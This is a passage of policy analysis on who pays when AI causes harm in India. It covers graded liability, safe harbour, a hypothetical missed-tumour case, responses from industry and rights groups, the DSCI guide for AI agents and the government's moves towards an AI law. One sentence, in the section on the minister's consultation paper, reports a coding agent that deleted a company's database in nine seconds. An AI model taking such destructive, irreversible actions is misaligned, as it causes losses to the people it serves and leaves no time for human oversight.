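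An intermediary that does not comply can lose its safe harbour. This is a serious threat to a social media platform, which would face claims over millions of other people's posts. It matters little to the operator of an image generator if the Committee was right that such systems do not qualify for safe harbour anyway. A company can have all the duties of an intermediary and still fail the conditions for safe harbour.

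In July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether generative AI services count as intermediaries, and whether the government would issue guidelines to distinguish systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the junior minister Jitin Prasada replied on 29 July that whether a service is an intermediary and qualifies for the exemption depends on its nature and functions, and on the Act and rules. ANI reported no commitment to issue guidelines.

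The answer is probably correct as law, but it leaves companies and claimants uncertain. A chatbot may quote a news article and then add its own allegation, so one response can involve both functions. Prasada's test resembles the function factor in graded liability, but it determines only whether a company has a defence, not how much it owes.

### An illustration: a missed tumour and a loss of ₹10 lakh

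Suppose a developer trains a model that interprets images. A vendor adapts it into a diagnostic tool and sells the tool to a private hospital. The tool marks a paying patient's scan as clear, the doctor accepts the result, and another hospital finds a tumour eight months later. The delay costs the patient ₹7 lakh in extra treatment and ₹3 lakh in lost earnings.

| Defendant | Possible claims | Main difficulty for the patient |
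|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Deficient service; negligence, including the doctor's | Proving that earlier treatment would have avoided the loss |
| Doctor | Negligence | A competent doctor might also have trusted the tool |
| Vendor | Product liability; negligence | Showing that the tool is a product and was defective |
| Developer | Product liability for a component; negligence | Tracing the error to the model and not to the vendor's changes |

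The hospital is the obvious party to sue. The patient paid for its services and is therefore a consumer, and under *Savita Garg* the hospital would have to show that it took due care. Proving this may be difficult after eight months. Directions from India's computer emergency response team, which the Committee listed among the rules relevant to AI, require organisations to keep system logs for only 180 days. If the hospital has deleted the record of what the tool displayed, its absence could weaken both the hospital's defence and the patient's claims against the vendor and the developer.

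The claim against the vendor depends on several untested points. The vendor could argue that the patient is not its consumer, because the hospital bought the tool for commercial use and the patient never bought it. It could also argue that lost earnings are economic loss, although the Act does cover other losses that result from an injury. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas say the medical device rules extend to diagnostic software. Those rules would help the patient if they supply the legal standard that the definition of "defect" requires.

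Warnings would only partly protect the vendor and the developer. Under section 87 (India Code), a manufacturer is not liable for inadequate warnings if only experts may legally use the product and the manufacturer took reasonable steps to warn them. A component maker has a similar exception if it warned the company that bought the component. If the vendor had told doctors that the tool misses small tumours, it might escape a claim over inadequate warnings, but the patient could still argue that missing them makes the tool's design defective.

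The DPDP Act and section 43A do not apply because nobody misused or leaked the patient's data. The February 2026 amendments do not apply either, because they deal with deceptive media. Section 79 would not protect the vendor, since the diagnosis is the tool's own output and not a third party's content.

If several defendants are liable, the patient may be able to collect the full ₹10 lakh from one of them. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas cites a consumer case in which Bajaj Auto, a dealer, a showroom and a service centre were jointly and severally liable for a defective motorcycle, so the buyer could claim the whole sum from any of them. But the firm found no structured method in the statutes it studied for allocating responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. If the hospital paid the patient, how much it recovered might well depend on its contract with the vendor.

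The three factors would be most useful at that stage. Suppose the developer had told the vendor not to use the model for diagnosis without clinical testing. The vendor tested it only on scans from another type of machine, the hospital skipped a local trial, and the doctor had two minutes for each scan. The vendor's function was to turn a general model into a medical tool, and the hospital's was to decide how doctors would use it. Both could anticipate the risk of a missed tumour, and both checked less than they should have. The developer gave a clear warning, and the doctor had little time to do better. The factors therefore suggest that the vendor and the hospital should bear most of the liability, and they give a court reasons for ranking the parties this way that the separate legal claims do not provide.

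The Guidelines do not turn the ranking into percentages. One court might assign 50% to the vendor, 35% to the hospital, 10% to the doctor and 5% to the developer, so the hospital would pay ₹3.5 lakh. Another might consider the missing trial the worst failure and assign the hospital 60%, or ₹6 lakh. Nothing in the Guidelines would show that either court was wrong.

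## Responses to the proposal and the move towards an AI law, November 2025 to December 2026

Industry bodies responded first, mostly favourably. Nasscom, the main trade association of India's IT industry, endorsed graded liability two days after MeitY released the Guidelines. In a statement carried in Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025), it described graded liability, voluntary measures and a penalty-free incident system as the core of a proportionate approach to risk. It also called the decision against a separate AI law "a near-verbatim reflection of our position".

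Nasscom wanted the government to learn from actual incidents and avoid regulating hypothetical harms. That is a sensible way to design duties such as audits, because early rules can easily target the wrong dangers. It works less well for compensation, because each incident that regulators learn from may have a victim who needs to know at once whom to claim from.

The software industry group BSA was also pleased, particularly that the Committee had tied obligations to the different roles of developers and deployers. But BSA's *India's AI Moment* (2025) complained that it was unclear how "graded liability" would work in practice and asked for more consultation. It had similar doubts about incident reporting, where it expected disputes over causation and each actor's role. A court would face the same questions in a compensation claim, so a report to the database could be valuable evidence. The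 Committee had promised reporting companies freedom from penalties, but not protection from lawsuits.

Law firms tended to see the reliance on existing law as a relief for their clients. Mondaq's *Marking the Beginning India's First Step Towards AI Regulation* described it as an attempt to hold wrongdoers accountable without imposing unnecessary compliance burdens, and noted that liability questions may change as AI systems become more autonomous.

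### Objections to voluntary measures

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group, treated the Guidelines as a constitutional matter as well as a technical one. In a response on The Wire, it said that it and others had asked during the consultation for stronger protections against surveillance and discrimination, and for binding duties on high-risk AI systems. Binding duties would also help claimants. If the law required a hospital to test its diagnostic software and the hospital didn't, a patient could point to a clear breach, which would give them much stronger grounds for a claim than a broken voluntary commitment.

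Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* warned that the principle of "innovation over restraint" could undermine the safeguards that the other principles need. Sinha thought the Guidelines achieved little beyond giving the government a framework to show at its AI summit in February 2026, and observed that the government had chosen only deepfakes for regulation.

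Amlan Mohanty, a member of the Committee, told the German broadcaster DW that India's voluntary approach gave developers more freedom to innovate than the European Union's AI Act, which imposes "strict, rule-based obligations". This is a reasonable defence of light regulation, but it doesn't address the complaint about liability. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas explains that people harmed by AI in the EU rely on a separate product liability directive and on national law. India could therefore make compensation easier to obtain without passing an AI Act.

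Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, said the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems. However, the Guidelines are not binding, so any restriction has to come from other laws or from a regulator.

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a single law covering AI in every sector. The AI (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, 2025, a private member's bill (one introduced by a member of Parliament who is not a minister), took the opposite approach and proposed penalties of up to ₹5 crore (50 million rupees). Private members' bills rarely become law in India, but this one illustrates a more punitive approach. Its maximum penalty is one-fiftieth of the ₹250 crore that the DPDP Act allows. That amount could ruin a start-up but would hardly affect a multinational developer. A penalty would also not by itself compensate the person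 harmed.

### Liability that follows control

In February 2026 the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas published the most detailed alternative, proposing that each party's responsibility should correspond to its influence and control over an AI system at each stage of the system's life. The firm argued that this would let courts divide liability among developers, deployers and others according to what they could affect. It added that courts could use control in place of causation when nobody can trace how the system produced a harmful output, by asking who was best placed to prevent the harm.

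India's Consumer Protection Act already reflects this idea by making a seller's "substantial control" over a product's design, testing or manufacture relevant to its liability. The firm wanted a clearer standard that would apply across the whole AI value chain.

Control resembles the function factor in the Guidelines, but the two can give different results. For example, a bank might rent a credit-scoring system whose model it cannot see or change. Its function of deciding who gets a loan seems to carry heavy responsibility, but it controls only the choice of vendor, the cut-off score and whether staff can override a refusal. A control test would hold the bank responsible for those choices and the vendor for the model. That seems fairer to the bank, and the bank would know what to do differently.

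The proposal, however, is in tension with the firm's own criticism of India's securities regulator. The firm argues that liability should follow fault, and so objects to the regulator making regulated businesses responsible for their AI tools wherever the error arose. But if control replaces proof of causation, a party could also be held liable because it might have prevented the harm, without proof that it caused it. This departure from fault may be justified when the victim cannot obtain the evidence.

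For the rules of proof, Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas looked mainly to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which works as follows:

- Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.
- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its ability to learn after sale.
- A company that substantially modifies a product in a way that affects safety is liable as a manufacturer.
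- A court can order a manufacturer to disclose technical evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses without good reason.
- Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court can presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.

Under these rules, a vendor whose diagnostic tool misread an Indian patient's scan could no longer defeat the patient's claim by withholding its test results. The firm warned against copying the European rules wholesale, because India may lack the capacity for detailed audits of algorithms. This concern applies more to rules that need regular inspections than to a presumption, which a judge can apply when a company withholds documents.

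The firm's certification safe harbour comes from a California bill, SB 813. The bill would have panels of independent experts certify AI systems and would give certified developers a defence against some civil claims. The firm suggested only that India study whether a similar scheme is feasible.

The firm was more definite about courts. It recommended that High Courts or sectoral forums set up AI benches, with technical experts to assist the judges, and that India consider a specialised AI court later. The reason for waiting is the history of the Intellectual Property Appellate Board, a specialist tribunal that had chronic vacancies. The Madras High Court struck down provisions that let people without judicial backgrounds hold key posts, and Parliament abolished the board in 2021. The firm suggested that India might first try a single bench in one High Court. That is prudent, but few people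 with a small claim against a chatbot company will reach a High Court.

The report said that putting guidance on liability into a law would help courts apply it consistently, but it took no position on whether India needed an AI law. It also acknowledged that even mature legal systems have not settled how to divide liability among several companies.

### The case for stretching existing law

Telecomlive's *Establishing predictable AI liability in India* presents a graded approach that stays closer to the Guidelines. It argues that policymakers should first identify the principles for liability, then interpret existing laws more broadly to cover harm from AI. Grading would allocate responsibility along the value chain and keep the system predictable and flexible.

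Extending existing statutes to AI is faster than passing a new law because courts can reinterpret them without waiting for Parliament, but it makes the law less predictable. One consumer commission might decide that a chatbot is a "product" while another decides that it isn't, and companies would have to wait for a higher court to resolve the conflict. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas feared that judges would extend the Consumer Protection Act to AI with no established test to guide them. Courts also cannot remove some limits through reinterpretation, such as the exclusion of economic loss from product liability claims.

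Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* makes a similar objection about the IT Act, which Parliament passed in 2000 without provisions for AI. According to Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?*, start-ups meanwhile rely on disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities (promises by one company to cover another's losses). The article cautions that a disclaimer may not protect a start-up that lacked reasonable safeguards if a user suffered measurable harm. It also predicts that the long-delayed Digital India Act will move India from broad safe harbour towards graded responsibility.

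The government tightened its rules on synthetic media in February 2026, and further draft amendments would have required clear disclosure at the start of AI-generated audio. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported that press bodies, including the Editors Guild of India, demanded "unconditional withdrawal", and that the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of censorship. Civil society groups thus did not all want more regulation. The IFF had asked for binding duties on high-risk systems, while the press bodies and the Law Centre objected to controls on what people publish.

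### Official doubts about existing law

In July 2026 the IT Secretary, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said that the time had probably come for separate legislation. About eight months earlier, the Guidelines had found a law unnecessary, but the Committee had limited that conclusion to the risks it saw "at this stage", so the Secretary's statement was not quite a reversal.

A month later Ravindran, who had chaired the Committee, published his working paper with Kumar and colleagues. ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026) described it as a test of the premise that existing statutes can govern AI. The authors concluded, with qualifications, that the premise holds for consumer products. They thought data providers and model developers could count as manufacturers. Companies that fine-tune models (adapt them with further training) could count as sellers or service providers,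 and companies that only use models could count as service providers. In principle, the Consumer Protection Act would then cover everyone in the chain.

The problem with the Act is that it assumes each party has a distinct role. Kumar and colleagues suggested that India could learn from chain-of-distribution liability, an American doctrine that makes every party that helped bring a product to the consumer liable for it. The victim would not have to work out which company was at fault. Graded liability could then determine how the companies divide the compensation among themselves, although the paper does not combine the two in this way.

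In March 2026 a Californian jury found Meta and Google liable for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. The jurors awarded $6 million and, ThePrint reports, held Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%. The companies planned to appeal. Kumar and colleagues, who discuss the verdict, caution that Indian consumer law focuses more on contracts and performance than on design. Even so, the jury divided responsibility without a detailed formula, which weakens the argument that courts cannot apportion liability until somebody works out exact weights. India lacks a clear instruction to courts to apportion it.

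The paper observed that Indian courts had seen no consumer cases about AI. This is its most damaging observation for the existing-law approach, because courts can only adapt old statutes to AI if people bring claims. The paper suggested that consumers know too little about their rights and that enforcement agencies lack technical capacity. It therefore recommended that the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI and developing standards, train consumer forums, and that the consumer protection authority raise awareness. For ordinary claimants, this would probably be more useful than a bench in a High Court. The paper also accepted that India might eventually need complementary legal regimes.

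### The minister's promise of a consultation paper

Concern over AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, added to the pressure in September. The coding agent that deleted a company's database had already shown how quickly such a system can cause a loss. The company's founder said the deletion took nine seconds, ThePrint reported, so no employee could have reviewed the decision in time.

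On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, said MeitY would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quoted him as saying that safety was the most important point. He called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society. He said legislation alone could not govern AI and India needed a "techno-legal solution". The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) listed harm to users among the consultation paper's subjects.

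Vaishnaw went further at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), which reported his remarks, noted that the government had taken the opposite position only months earlier.

His remarks leave open what such a law would contain. At the first event he said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks. A ministry could turn this into safety duties, penalties or compensation for victims, which would have quite different effects. "Industry" also covers both a developer that trains a model and a small company that uses it, and graded liability was supposed to distinguish between the two. A law about safety and deepfakes could easily pass without specifying who must pay for a wrong diagnosis.

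### An industry guide to liability for AI agents

The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body that Nasscom set up, did not wait for the government. It released a liability guide for AI agents in October. As Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) explains, the guide proposes no new standards. It applies established legal doctrines to systems that several vendors have built together. Besides model providers, it assigns responsibility to five groups:

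- organisations that use agents
- service providers and integrators
- product companies and start-ups
- providers of tools and frameworks
- cloud and infrastructure providers

This describes the market more realistically than the Committee's division into developers, deployers and users. It includes the integrator, a role the Bhopal law students had wanted the government to recognise.

Under the guide, how these groups share liability depends largely on who hosts and controls the AI. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to approve refunds, and the agent pays ₹20 lakh to fraudsters. If a vendor runs the agent on its own servers and controls its updates, the retailer may be able to recover part of the loss from the vendor. If the retailer downloads a model, runs it on its own machines and writes the agent's instructions, it will probably bear most of the loss. The DSCI calls this a paradox, because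 the company that gains the most control over its AI also loses its "external liability shield".

The rule gives companies a practical question to ask before they sign a contract. But while a retailer that hosts the agent itself can keep detailed records and stop the agent quickly, the prospect of greater liability might persuade it to hand both tasks to a vendor. Hosting also has little bearing on defects that arose in training, since a flawed model stays flawed wherever it runs. The guide partly addresses this by rejecting any either/or choice between holding the user organisation liable and holding the companies upstream liable, which it describes as legally flawed and commercially paralysing.

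The DSCI also warned about AI that enters a company unnoticed, through browsers, office assistants or features in existing software. A company may be accountable for a tool it never had a chance to assess. Under the Guidelines, the company's liability might depend on whether it should have anticipated the risk.

How far established doctrines will apply to AI agents is still uncertain. Under the Indian Contract Act, a principal is bound by what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority, but the Act dates from 1872 and was written with human agents in mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), published the same month as the guide, found that no court had yet ruled on an AI agent's act as such, and that no legal regime divided responsibility among the chain of parties behind an AI agent. The DSCI's allocation is therefore a well-informed prediction that a judge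 could disagree with.

The same work recommends controls that could also serve as evidence of due diligence, including limits on the value of transactions, lists of approved counterparties and human approval above a threshold. The retailer could, for example, require an employee to approve any refund over ₹10,000. But the work warns that the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. An employee who approves 400 refunds a day from a one-line summary has little real control. A record of what the employee could see would help a court place responsibility on the people who designed the process.

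### What the government had put in place by December 2026

The consultation paper missed the minister's deadline. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay on 6 December, about four weeks after the deadline. The ministry's explanation is plausible, because a paper that ignored the newest models would soon be out of date. But models will keep improving, so the ministry could give the same explanation for any later delay.

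The planned institutions have made more progress. In February, the government's press office, PIB, said that India was institutionalising a whole-of-government model for AI. In August, a paper by Kumar and colleagues described two of the bodies as "recently constituted". These are the AI Governance and Economic Group, apparently the coordinating body that the Guidelines had called the AI Governance Group, and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which is to advise it. Kumar and colleagues asked both to study the gaps in consumer law with the consumer protection authority. Involving the authority would add a consumer perspective, which the drafting Committee had lacked.

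It is much less clear whether MeitY has produced the documents companies were told to expect. The Committee had asked for a master circular and a compliance schedule, and the period it suggested for the schedule ended in November 2026. In August, Kumar and colleagues were still asking officials to clarify how consumer law overlaps with data protection and other sectoral laws, which is the kind of question a master circular should help answer. The DSCI's guide gave companies some of this clarification, but it has no official force.

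Agencies have begun to develop their own risk classifications. CERT-In, the computer emergency response team, set out risk levels in guidelines in November, after the telecom regulator issued its own draft in October. This fits the Committee's preference for sectoral oversight but does not replace the national classification it wanted, because a telecom company's customer service agent could fall under both documents and a hospital's diagnostic tool might fall under neither.
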